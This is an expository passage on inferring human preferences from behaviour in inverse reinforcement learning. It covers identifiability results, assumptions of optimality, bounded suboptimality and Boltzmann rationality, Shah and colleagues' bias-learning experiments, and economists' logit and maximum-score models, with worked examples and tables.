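The conjecture seems less secure than the theorems. If Nora's wants and her way of thinking cause her moves, the shortest program for those moves might store both. The reasonable pair would then be barely more complex than the policy itself. But even then, it would only be as simple as the degenerate pairs, give or take c.

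Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that the result still holds if the measure includes running time as well as length. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because its reward is already as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't rule out the other two. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an analyst could get around this by using the indifferent pair in some states and the rational pair in the rest.

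Manski's 2026 article on underdetermined theories criticises Occam's razor on different grounds. He finds simplicity vague, except for algorithms, where it can refer to the amount of computation required. He also asks whether choosing one hypothesis because it is simple leads to good decisions, a question he believes philosophers of science have not addressed. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity, and choosing their rational pair because it is simple would lead to a bad decision. A helper who accepted that pair would conclude that Nora wants to make exactly the moves she makes and, if asked to play for her, would reproduce her losing games.

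Under Manski's approach, the analyst keeps every hypothesis that the data and credible assumptions allow. With no assumptions, the helper then faces at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call for "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observing behaviour cannot supply these beliefs. The club members have no special access to what Nora wants either, so if they agree that she wants to win, they must share some such assumption.

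### Judging a model by its predictions

Economists have a well-known defence of unrealistic assumptions about behaviour in Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), which held that the ultimate goal of a science is to predict what nobody has yet observed. On this view, a model can be useful even if people don't think the way it describes. An article in Evonomics quotes his example of an expert billiard player, whose shots one might predict by supposing that he works out the angles from mathematical formulas. Friedman was confident in this hypothesis because he thought that anyone who couldn't reach much the same result by some means would not be an expert, not because he believed that players do the calculations.

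This defence is good if the purpose is to predict shots, but the example takes the player's reward for granted. Calling him an expert presupposes that he is trying to pot the balls and usually succeeds. Suppose instead that a player keeps missing the pockets. He could be a poor player who wants to pot the balls or a skilled one who wants to miss, and an analyst could make either hypothesis predict each shot equally well.

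*The Methodology of Positive Economics* addresses hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. In a passage that Manski quotes, Friedman says that the choice among them "must to some extent be arbitrary", though simplicity and fruitfulness are relevant. Manski objects that Friedman never explains why a scientist should choose only one. The choice may be harmless when the goal is prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's work, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. Physicists could use either, so it doesn't matter in practice which is more probable. But when two explanations of a person's preferences make the same predictions, an assistant who acts on the wrong one may do the opposite of what the person wants.

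Testing more predictions, as a defender of Friedman might suggest, would not remove the need for assumptions. The analyst could check whether Nora smiles when she wins and whether she pays for lessons, and the results would persuade most people. But smiling and paying are also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes them, and the theorem covers complete policies. They are evidence that Nora wants to win only if the analyst assumes something about when people smile or what they pay for.

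### Learning how a person plans

Manski's law compares assumptions while holding the data fixed, so an analyst might hope to replace assumptions with richer data. The data would have to be of a new kind, because the theorem already gives the analyst all of the person's behaviour. One option is data on how she reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is high. If she wants to flatter him, she judges from his confidence that he has the better hand and calls because she expects to lose. An analyst who could read her thought process as a computer program could tell which reward she has, provided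 he knew what the program's variables stood for. In a human brain, he would first have to find that out.

Another option is to observe people on tasks where the analyst already knows what they want, learn how they plan, and then use the learned planner to infer what they want in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An analyst who assumes that she gives too much weight to short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this inference could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

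The experiment used grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried positive or negative rewards. A simulated demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and five had a bias:

- Two discounted the future hyperbolically, one foreseeing its own temptations and the other not.
- One could plan only a few steps ahead.
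- One was overconfident that its moves would work, and one was underconfident.

Each of the six demonstrators also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network structured like the standard calculation of values, so that they could adjust both the planner and the rewards to match the observed behaviour.

Shah and colleagues compared several ways of training the network. Two versions stood in for the usual assumptions: before inferring any rewards, one learned to imitate an optimal agent and the other a Boltzmann-rational agent. A third learned the demonstrator's own planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. A fourth had no known rewards, so it first learned to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and rewards together. To see how much that initial imitation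 mattered, they also ran the joint training without it. They also tried replacing the network with an exact calculation for a nearly optimal agent.

They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also measured how often the method predicted the demonstrator's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

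| Method | Average share of maximum reward | Moves predicted, range over demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 54–62% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 54–63% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 55–63% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, from an optimal start | 86.4% | 56–64% |
| The same without the optimal start | 2.6% | 62–73% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimality | 71.9% | 20–26% |

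Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model, and its advantage was largest for demonstrators that were both biased and noisy. For the noisy hyperbolic discounter that did not foresee temptation, learning the planner using known rewards achieved 98.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 77.3% when assuming Boltzmann rationality and 52.8% when assuming optimality. Assuming optimality did better for some demonstrators without noise, including the overconfident one.

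The method that best predicted the behaviour of each of the twelve demonstrators inferred almost worthless rewards. The exact calculation predicted barely better than a random guess among five moves, yet its rewards were far more useful. Predicting moves was hard partly because several were often equally good, but this still counts against a Friedman-style defence of the inferred rewards, because the predictions were for new grids. The joint method without the optimal start also scored 2.6% for each demonstrator separately, which suggests that its inferred rewards hardly depended on which demonstrator's behaviour it was given. If so, the method had inferred something close to the indifferent pair.

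Shah and colleagues are pessimistic about their approach because using an approximate network lost more reward than learning the bias gained. With the optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. It also beat that network with every noiseless biased demonstrator. But it obtained only 8.7% with the unbiased noisy demonstrator, and both successful learning methods beat it on average. Shah and colleagues' pessimism therefore seems right for demonstrators that make no random mistakes, but people do make such mistakes.

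### The assumptions that remain

Each successful learning method still needed assumptions. Joint training relied on the demonstrator being close to optimal, and its result fell from 86.4% to 2.6% without that assumption. The researchers point out that, without it, a planner that maximises a reward and one that minimises the negative of that reward fit the behaviour equally well. Near-optimality is a weaker assumption about rationality than exact optimality, but it is still one, and it would be least credible for someone like Nora.

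In the simulation, the known rewards were data because the programmers had set them. With real people, recording a reward as known requires an assumption about what they want. An experimenter could pay Nora £20 for each win and record winning as her goal, but she might still prefer to let a nervous opponent win. The assumption may be very credible in a short task with a large prize.

Both methods also assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different areas of life. Manski makes a related point about randomised experiments, his main example of enriching the data. Random assignment makes it credible to compare treatments within the group studied, but applying the result to another population requires also assuming that people there would respond the same way. Likewise, a planner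 learned from Nora's paid games may describe how she plans in those games well and still be wrong about how she plans on Thursday evenings.

Later work has been less ambitious, estimating part of a behavioural model from data on people and assuming the rest. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) keeps the Boltzmann form but fits beta to real data for each type of feedback, since people may find it harder to give a demonstration than to compare two options. Fitting beta improved the learned rewards even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model leaves out. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows for people attending to some features of a task more than others. A robot collects demonstrations, directs the person's attention to the features it is still unsure about, and collects more. The method gives the two sets of demonstrations different levels of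 rationality but assumes the same reward for both. The researchers chose these levels using simulated human feedback, so the credibility of the levels depends on how well the simulation resembles people.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers people's biases from their behaviour. Earlier work on learning people's mistakes assumed that a person's policy stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption, so its method would suit Nora if she were slowly improving.

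The most direct descendant of Shah and colleagues' method uses no planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The behaviour need not be an attempt to achieve anything, and could be a gesture. They report near-ceiling performance on Shah and colleagues' benchmark and good results on simulated robot tasks, even from very poor demonstrations. They also prove that with enough data the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour, provided behaviour and rewards are related in the same way in training and in use.

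That condition replaces the behavioural model, and it is just as important. Suppose the training data contain many players whose games look like Nora's, and nine in ten of them wanted to win while the rest wanted to lose. If winning is worth 1 to the first group and −1 to the second, a network that minimises squared error will predict 0.8 for Nora, and a helper will sensibly encourage her to win. At a club where parents lose to their children on purpose, the same network would still predict 0.8 for any parent whose games looked like Nora's.

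## Assuming that people act optimally

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000), which formally introduced the subject, assumed that the observed person never makes a mistake. Ng and Russell found a condition that describes all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

We can illustrate this by adding a cellar to the kitchen and garden from the potential shaping example. At each step, a man can stay where he is or move to either of the other places. He earns g for each step he begins in the garden, k for each he begins in the kitchen, and c for each he begins in the cellar, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. He always goes straight to the garden and stays there. The problem is to infer what he wants from this behaviour.

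### Ng and Russell's inequality

The condition applies to rewards that depend only on the state. Write a₁ for whatever action the person takes in each state. His policy is optimal exactly when, for every state i and every other action a,

(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

- R lists the reward of each state.
- P_a₁ is the table of transition probabilities when the person follows his policy, with one row per state, and I is the identity matrix.
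- (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R gives the value of each state to someone who keeps following that policy. The inverse equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, which adds up the person's discounted chances of being in each state at every future step.
- P_a(i) is the row of next-state probabilities after action a in state i. The difference P_a₁(i) − P_a(i) is therefore how much likelier each next state becomes if he takes his usual action instead of a.

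The inequality requires his usual action to lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those the alternative would lead to. The reward of the present state cancels because he gets it whichever action he takes.

In the example, the garden is worth 10g to the man, since he stays there forever. The kitchen is worth k + 9g and the cellar c + 9g, since he leaves after one step. Going to the garden instead of the kitchen gains him 10g − (k + 9g) = g − k. All the inequalities reduce to g ≥ k and g ≥ c. An analyst who watched him forever would learn that he likes the garden at least as much as the kitchen and the cellar, but not how large the difference is or which of those two he prefers.

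Setting R to 0 everywhere makes the left-hand side 0, so the zero reward satisfies the inequality for every policy in every environment. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal too. Excluding only the zero reward achieves little, because a reward of 5 in all three places also makes every policy optimal, and a reward of 5 in the garden and 4.999 elsewhere makes the man's policy optimal even though it earns him barely more than the alternatives.

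### Picking one reward from the set

Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding what they call "natural heuristics", which pick the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. As Komanduru and Honorio restate the method, a program maximises

(sum over states of the gap between the usual action and the next best) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards)

while keeping the inequalities and letting no reward exceed a chosen size. The gap is the left-hand side of the inequality for the best alternative. The penalty expresses a taste for simplicity, since it favours rewards that are zero in most states, and the analyst chooses its weight λ.

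If rewards may run from −1 to 1, the program gives these answers for the man in the garden:

| λ | Garden | Kitchen | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

His behaviour is the same in every row, so the analyst's choice of λ alone determines whether we infer that he hates the kitchen, doesn't mind it or wants nothing at all. Every row also rates the kitchen and the cellar equally, although none of his choices show that he does. If a storm closes the garden, a helper with any of these rewards will have no reason to take him to the kitchen instead of the cellar.

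Komanduru and Honorio observe that Ng and Russell chose these criteria to get a unique solution. Their own method looks for the smallest reward under which the usual action beats every other by at least 1. For the man, this gives the middle row of the table. It excludes the zero reward, but only by assuming that no other action is as good as the one he takes. The margin helps when an analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. A small error can then break an inequality that only just holds, and Komanduru and Honorio prove that a margin protects against this once the sample is large enough. This makes the reward convenient to estimate, but it isn't evidence that the man has it.

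A margin or simplicity rule therefore adds an assumption about rewards rather than behaviour. The assumption is very strong because it can reduce an infinite set of rewards to one. No behaviour could be evidence against it, since the rule chooses among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. It might still be credible for other reasons. For example, someone who knew that the man cared about only one place in the house would have grounds for the simplicity penalty.

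Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, report that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from the identified set and then treat it as the true one. They object that the methods they cite never estimate how much would be lost if that reward were wrong.

### What an optimal policy fixes

The inequalities g ≥ k and g ≥ c allow for ties, so the man might like the cellar just as much and go to the garden out of habit. An analyst can exclude this by assuming that he uses every optimal action, so that he would sometimes go to the cellar if it were equally good. The inequalities then become g > k and g > c. Skalse and Abate prove that, under this assumption, two rewards lead to the same behaviour only if exactly the same policies are optimal under both.

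Optimal behaviour usually doesn't reveal how the reward ranks the other policies. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with one state and two actions, some pairs of rewards produce the same behaviour but rank policies differently. With one state and two actions, knowing which action is better is enough to rank every policy. A third action brings back the problem of the kitchen and the cellar. With two states and two actions in each, the analyst knows the right action in both states but not which of the two mistakes would be worse.

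An analyst can sometimes rank every policy from optimal behaviour alone. For example, if a person in an environment with only one state uses two of three actions, those two are equally good and the third is worse. Skalse and Abate consider such cases marginal. They expect that two rewards with the same optimal policies can be far apart in most environments, but they do not calculate how far.

All this assumes that the person uses every optimal action. Under the other tie-breaking rules that Skalse and Abate consider, the policy does not even determine which policies are optimal. If the man always goes to the same one of several equally good places, his trips to the garden are consistent with the cellar being just as good. In his case, this adds only rewards with exact ties to the identified set. Two places are rarely worth exactly the same to anyone, but the zero reward is among those added,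 so the analyst can no longer be sure that the man wants anything.

Optimality thus asks a great deal of a person and tells the analyst fairly little. It requires the right action in every state that the person reaches, however complicated the consequences. What it cannot reveal is how bad the rejected actions are, because someone who never makes mistakes avoids a slightly worse action as reliably as a terrible one. (The model is also fragile: Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no misspecification.)

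### Allowing mistakes up to a limit

Optimality becomes more credible if the person may fall short of the best by a limited amount, as in the drinks example. Suppose a woman chooses A over B, and that the reward a for A and the reward b for B both lie between 0 and 1. If she is optimal, then a ≥ b, which holds for half of all possible pairs. Suppose instead that her choice may fall short of the best by at most e. This rules out only the pairs in which b exceeds a by more than e. Plotted on a square with a on one axis and b on the other, those pairs form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − e and an area of (1 − e)²/2. The share of pairs still allowed is therefore

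1 − (1 − e)²/2

| e | Pairs allowed | Allowed pairs in which A is at least as good as B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 57% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

By Manski's law, the assumption becomes easier to believe as e grows, and at e = 1 it excludes nothing.

Counting pairs by area gives every pair equal weight, which is not necessarily neutral. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that weighting all rewards within fixed limits equally makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal. An analyst who reads the last column as a probability is therefore making another assumption, that all pairs are equally likely.

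The percentages change smoothly with e, but the analyst knows that A is at least as good as B at e = 0 and no longer knows this at e = 0.01. With e = 0.2, the assumption excludes rewards of 0 for A and 0.9 for B, but it allows 0 for A and 0.1 for B, which describe the same preference on a smaller scale. In any environment, multiplying a reward function by a small enough positive number makes every policy fall short of the best by less than e. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, so a limit on the shortfall cannot exclude any ranking unless something outside the model fixes the scale.

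Sometimes the scale of the reward is known. If a reward of 1 means £100, then e = 0.2 means that the woman never gives up more than £20, and a helper who copies her choice will cost her at most that. The analyst could also express e as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst options. Any e below 1 then implies that she has not chosen the worst option, unless all the options are equally good, so the analyst learns a little about her preferences.

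### Several people with known shortfalls

Researchers have mostly used limits of this kind to shrink the identified set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) still assume that one person is exactly optimal, but add others who share the same reward and perform less well. Their example is a racing team that observes professionals, test drivers and newcomers. For each weaker driver, the analyst knows a number ξ such that the driver's expected total reward from any starting state is at most ξ below the professional's.

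Suppose the professional takes line A through a bend and the newcomer takes line B, with rewards a and b. The professional's choice implies that a ≥ b. Because the analyst already knows that the newcomer loses at most ξ in reward by choosing badly, the newcomer's choice implies that a exceeds b by at most ξ. If ξ = 0.2 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the professional's choice alone allows 50% of the possible pairs (a, b), and adding the newcomer's reduces this to 18%.

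Poiani and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that each reward consistent with the professional's policy consists of a potential-shaping term, which the analyst can never determine, and a set of gaps, which measure how much worse each action is than the professional's. Each weaker driver limits the gaps for the actions that he takes and the professional doesn't, so a driver who copies the professional adds no information.

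Without weaker drivers, a gap can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If a newcomer always takes line B, the gap is at most ξ. If he takes it 1% of the time and passes the bend once, the gap is at most 100ξ. With ξ = 0.2 that limit is 20, which adds no restriction because the gap already can't exceed 10. Poiani and colleagues prove that the task with extra drivers never needs fewer samples than the task with the professional alone, and can need many more if the weaker drivers' choices vary a lot. When the values of ξ are small enough, a method that samples every situation equally often does about as well as any method could.

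Scale is again a problem, because any reward that fits the professional will also fit the newcomer once the analyst scales it down enough. Adding drivers therefore rules out no ranking of policies. It does limit how much is at stake in confusing A with B, which is useful to a team that measures reward in seconds or pounds.

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) don't assume that the expert is perfect. They measure a reward's compatibility by how far the observed policy falls short of the best policy under that reward. They define the identified set for a single person whose shortfall lies between two known numbers, L and U. Setting both to 0 gives exact optimality, and raising U gives the weaker assumption about the woman choosing between A and B. They prove that the amount of data needed to judge whether a reward is compatible grows at the same rate for a suboptimal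 person as for an optimal one.

If L is raised to 0.1, the analyst knows that the woman fell short by at least 0.1, so she must have picked the worse option, and B is better than A. This also rules out the zero reward, under which no choice falls short. A known minimum error is therefore far more informative than a known maximum, but it is hard to see how an analyst could learn it without already knowing what the woman wants.

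The same doubt applies to ξ. A racing team can compare a newcomer's lap times with the professional's, but the difference measures his shortfall only if the drivers' reward is speed. If they also care about tyre wear or safety, the measurement will be wrong. Poiani and colleagues take ξ as given, and Lazzati and colleagues do the same with L and U. Their theorems show what follows from these limits, but whoever supplies the limits has to justify them.

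### How far short people fall

Measuring people's mistakes requires a task whose best action is known. Knowing the best action requires an assumption about what people want, as with Nora's paid games. That assumption is easy to accept in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with a goat behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In *The Monty Hall Dilemma* (1995), Donald Granberg and Thad Brown gave the problem to 228 people, and only 13% switched.

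An analyst who assumed optimality would conclude that the other 87% liked goats at least as much as cars. Allowing for mistakes does not fix this. If the car is worth 1 and the goat 0, staying falls short by 1/3, so any e below 1/3 excludes the true reward. But staying never falls short by more than a third of the difference in value between the two prizes, so with rewards between 0 and 1, an e of 1/3 excludes nothing. No value of e gives a conclusion about cars and goats that is both informative and true. The contestants misjudged the probabilities, and an analyst who uses the correct ones will mistake that error for an unusual preference between the prizes.

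Many people choose suboptimally even with their own money and more time to decide. *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2011) studied employees over 59½ at seven American companies that matched part of what employees paid into a retirement account. These employees were old enough to withdraw the money without a penalty, so contributing too little to get the full match meant giving up free money, however much they preferred spending now to saving. At the average company, 36% of them did so, losing an average of 1.6% of their annual pay, or $507.

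If these people want more money, about a third of them did not act optimally, but it might be credible to assume a modest limit on the size of their mistakes. The limit would have to be well above 1.6% of pay, because that figure is the average loss and the limit has to cover the largest. Some of them may also have hated paperwork enough to give up $507 to avoid it, in which case they made no mistake. The contribution records are consistent with both explanations.

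## Assuming Boltzmann rationality

Unlike an optimal person, a Boltzmann-rational one makes mistakes, and she makes minor ones more often than serious ones. If she takes the worse of two actions four times in ten, the difference between them matters much less to her than if she takes it once in a thousand times. An analyst who knows exactly how the frequency of a mistake depends on how serious it is can therefore use the frequency to measure how much the difference matters to her.

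### How mistakes measure preferences

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of action a in state s is exp(β·Q*(s, a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available actions. The sum cancels when we compare two actions in the same state:

P(a | s) / P(b | s) = exp(β·[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)])

Taking logarithms gives

ln [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β·[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)]

The analyst can observe everything on the left, so if he knows β he can calculate the difference in value between any two actions. With β = 1, a person who takes the better action nine times as often as the worse one values it 2.2 more. If she takes it 99 times as often, she values it 4.6 more.

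We can apply this to the kitchen and garden from the potential shaping example, where staying in the garden earns 1 per step, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.9. A woman who acts as well as possible gets a discounted total of 10 if she starts in the garden and 9 if she starts in the kitchen. From the garden, going inside and coming straight back out is worth 8.1, or 1.9 less than staying. From the kitchen, waiting one more step before leaving is also worth 8.1, or 0.9 less than leaving immediately. A Boltzmann-rational woman with a β of 1 therefore stays in the garden 87% of the time and leaves the kitchen 71% of the time.

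An analyst who knows only these two percentages can recover the gaps of 1.9 and 0.9 by taking logarithms. To get a reward function he also needs the value of being in each place, which her behaviour doesn't reveal. He can choose any two numbers for these values, and the reward for each step is then

value of the present state − gap − 0.9 × value of the next state

where the gap is how far the action falls short of the best one. Three choices give these rewards:

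| Step | Gap | Reward if kitchen = 9, garden = 10 | Reward if kitchen = 9, garden = 0 | Reward if both = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in kitchen | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Kitchen to garden | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay in garden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Garden to kitchen | 1.9 | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

The columns for garden values of 10 and 0, with the kitchen at 9, are R₁ and R₂ from the earlier example. Changing the assumed values is potential shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution when the analyst knows β, γ and the transition probabilities. The ambiguity from S′-redistribution arises because the calculation uses only each action's expected reward.

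This is enough to rank every policy in the same environment, because a policy's shortfall from the best one is the discounted sum of the gaps of the actions it takes, and all three columns have the same gaps. Starting in the kitchen, a policy that never leaves loses 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 9. A policy that shuttles back and forth loses 1.9 at every second step, which also comes to 9. An analyst who assumed optimality would know that both policies contain mistakes, but not that they are equally bad.

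Redistribution is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose the garden door starts to jam one time in a hundred. The woman has never tried the door and failed, so a reward of minus a million for that outcome fits her past behaviour as well as a reward of 0.

### The maximum causal entropy model

The maximum causal entropy model has the same exponential form but a different account of the future. A Boltzmann-rational person values each action as if she would make no more mistakes after it, which is false. In the entropy model, she gets a bonus for acting unpredictably and takes her future randomness into account. As Skalse and colleagues set it out, the value of a state is then not the highest Q in that state but

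(1/β) × ln [sum over actions of exp(β·Q)]

where Q includes future bonuses. This model leaves the same kind of ambiguity, potential shaping and redistribution, but it can assign a different reward to the same behaviour.

For example, take the woman who stays in the garden 87% of the time and leaves the kitchen 71% of the time. If we choose the potentials so that both kitchen steps earn 0, the Boltzmann model gives a reward of 1 for staying in the garden and 0 for going inside, while the entropy model gives 1.20 and 0.20. The rewards differ because her choices are less predictable in the kitchen, where the entropy bonus exceeds the cost of her mistakes by 0.34 per step, compared with 0.14 in the garden. Each garden step must therefore earn 0.20 more in the entropy model for her to leave the kitchen as often.

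Potential shaping cannot remove this difference, which affects the ranking of policies. Never leaving the kitchen and shuttling are equally good under the Boltzmann reward, but shuttling is better under the entropy reward because each visit to the garden earns something. Each model determines a ranking, but analysts who can't tell which model is right don't know whether she would rather shuttle or stay in. For a single choice with no consequences, such as picking a drink at the office, the two models coincide.

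### Uncertainty about beta

The calculations so far assume that β is 1. If the analyst knows only that the tea drinker's β lies between 0.5 and 2, the gap between tea and coffee, (ln 2)/β, lies between 0.35 and 1.39, and the gap between coffee and water lies between 0.55 and 2.20. These intervals overlap, but the coffee-water gap is always 1.58 times the tea-coffee gap because the same β divides both.

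An unknown constant β therefore does no harm as long as nobody has to weigh her wants against anything else. Suppose she picks tea twice as often as coffee, a colleague picks coffee four times as often as tea, and there is only one pot. If they have the same β, his preference is twice as strong as hers and the pot should hold coffee. If his β is more than twice hers, her preference is the stronger. The analyst can't tell from their choices whether the colleague cares more or just makes fewer mistakes. (Adding up two people's rewards raises problems of its own.)

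It is also hard to believe that a person is equally careful everywhere. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Osher Lerner (2024) replaces β with a function β(s), so that a person can make more mistakes in unfamiliar states. In the kitchen and garden example, the analyst then learns only that β times the gap is 0.9 in one place and 1.9 in the other. If β is 1 in the kitchen and 2 in the garden, the loss is 9 from never leaving the kitchen and 4.5 from shuttling. Swapping the two values of β swaps the losses.

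When β can vary freely between states, the analyst can identify only the order of the actions within each state and, where a state has three or more actions, the ratios of the gaps between their values. He knows the best policy but not which of two mistakes in different states is worse. Assuming optimality would tell him no more than this, and would require him to believe that people never make mistakes. Anyone who only wants the best policy therefore seems to have little reason to prefer the optimality assumption.

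Lerner observes that the reward and rationality parameters are redundant for a single person, and proposes watching several people who share a reward. This doesn't fully remove the redundancy, because if everyone's β in the garden doubled and the reward gap there halved, they would all behave exactly as before. The analyst also needs a restriction, such as assuming that one person is equally careful everywhere or that β depends on only a few features of the state. Lerner's preprint doesn't test the proposal on people.

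### An unknown noise distribution

Economists call the Boltzmann formula logit when they apply it to single choices, and they usually derive it from random utility. In this model, each time a person chooses, she adds a random term to the value of every option and picks the highest total. If the terms are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula. A different distribution gives a different relation between value gaps and choice frequencies, so an analyst who takes logarithms to infer the gaps will get them wrong.

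Charles Manski's maximum score method of 1975 doesn't require a known distribution for the random terms. It describes the value of an option as a weighted sum of its attributes, such as the price and duration of a trip. For each candidate set of weights, the analyst predicts that each person takes the option with the highest weighted sum, and gives the weights one point for every correct prediction. The analyst then chooses the weights with the highest score. In *The ET Interview* (2019), Manski explained to Elie Tamer that the method relies on the random terms being independent and identically distributed across the options in a choice set. People are then more likely to choose better options, whatever the distribution. This is one way to arrive at the ordering assumption from the drinks example.

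Manski weakened the assumption further in 1985, for choices between two options. The random difference between the options may be large in some situations and small in others, as long as its median is zero. The person then takes the better option at least half the time, and the analyst can use only that fact.

For example, suppose the train costs £2 more than the bus, and a commuter takes the train more than half the time only when it saves her over ten minutes. If her values are a weighted sum of money and time, she values a minute at 20p. With enough variation in prices and journey times, the analyst can still find the ratio of the weights, but not how strongly she feels about either.

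How much the median assumption identifies depends heavily on the reward being a weighted sum. Nathan Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that for more flexible reward functions it generally identifies only the signs of reward differences. Any other reward whose differences have the same signs fits the data equally well.

Kallus also studies an intermediate assumption, in which the noise distribution is unknown but the same for every comparison. Equal frequencies then imply equal gaps. If the drinker picks tea over coffee as often as she picks coffee over water, the gap between tea and water must be twice the gap between tea and coffee. With enough options, an analyst can add up equal gaps to measure every gap up to a common scale. Kallus proves a version of this for three or more options whose gaps vary enough.

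For choices between two options, the assumptions compare as follows:

| Assumption about mistakes | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β known | Every gap |
| Boltzmann, β unknown but constant | The ratios of the gaps |
| Boltzmann, β free in each situation | Which option is better |
| One unknown noise distribution for all comparisons | The ratios of the gaps, given enough varied options |
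| Noise with median zero, otherwise free | Which option is better |

Manski's law recommends against assuming the exponential formula in two cases. If there are many options and the noise is the same throughout, the formula adds no information about the ratios of the reward gaps. If the noise varies freely between situations, it adds no information about the order of the rewards either. The formula is worth assuming when there are few options, or when the analyst believes in a particular β.

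### Why researchers adopted the exponential formula

Lecture notes from the University of Chicago (2023) justify the formula by deriving it from two axioms of Duncan Luce. The first is that every option has a positive chance of being chosen. The second, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding options to a menu doesn't change the odds between the options already on it.

The derivation takes water as the reference drink and defines v as the logarithm of the odds of picking a drink over water. The odds between any two drinks are then the exponential of the difference in their v. Since these odds are the same on every menu, the probability of picking a drink is always proportional to exp(v). But v only summarises behaviour. Someone who mostly drinks what she likes least could satisfy both axioms, so treating v as β times how much she wants each drink is a further assumption.

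Historically, convenience seems to have mattered more than the axioms. Daniel McFadden, who brought the logit model into economics, recalls in ACCESS Magazine that economists in 1971 had no theory or statistical tools for forecasting choices between discrete options, such as driving or taking the bus. He drew on the psychological work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to develop a theory that he could apply to data. Manski, who attended a short course McFadden gave at MIT that year, told Tamer that the extreme value distribution was "purely for computational convenience". McFadden was explicit about this and wanted to weaken the assumptions from the start.

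McFadden tested the model on the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) system before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

McFadden says that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", which weakens the support that their almost perfect forecast gives the model. They had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much people would use buses once BART was running. The total was right, which might be enough for a transport planner, but someone who wanted to know how much commuters disliked walking would have got the wrong answer from the model.

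### Evidence on people

The independence of irrelevant alternatives is the easiest of the formula's implications to doubt. Suppose the woman picks tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and water 10%, and the office then starts serving the same tea in blue cups as well as white ones. The Boltzmann formula implies that she will now pick tea 75% of the time and coffee less than 19%. More plausibly, she will pick tea as often as before but split it evenly between the cups, so that she picks each tea 30% of the time and coffee 30%. An analyst who applies the formula to those figures will conclude that she likes tea and coffee equally.

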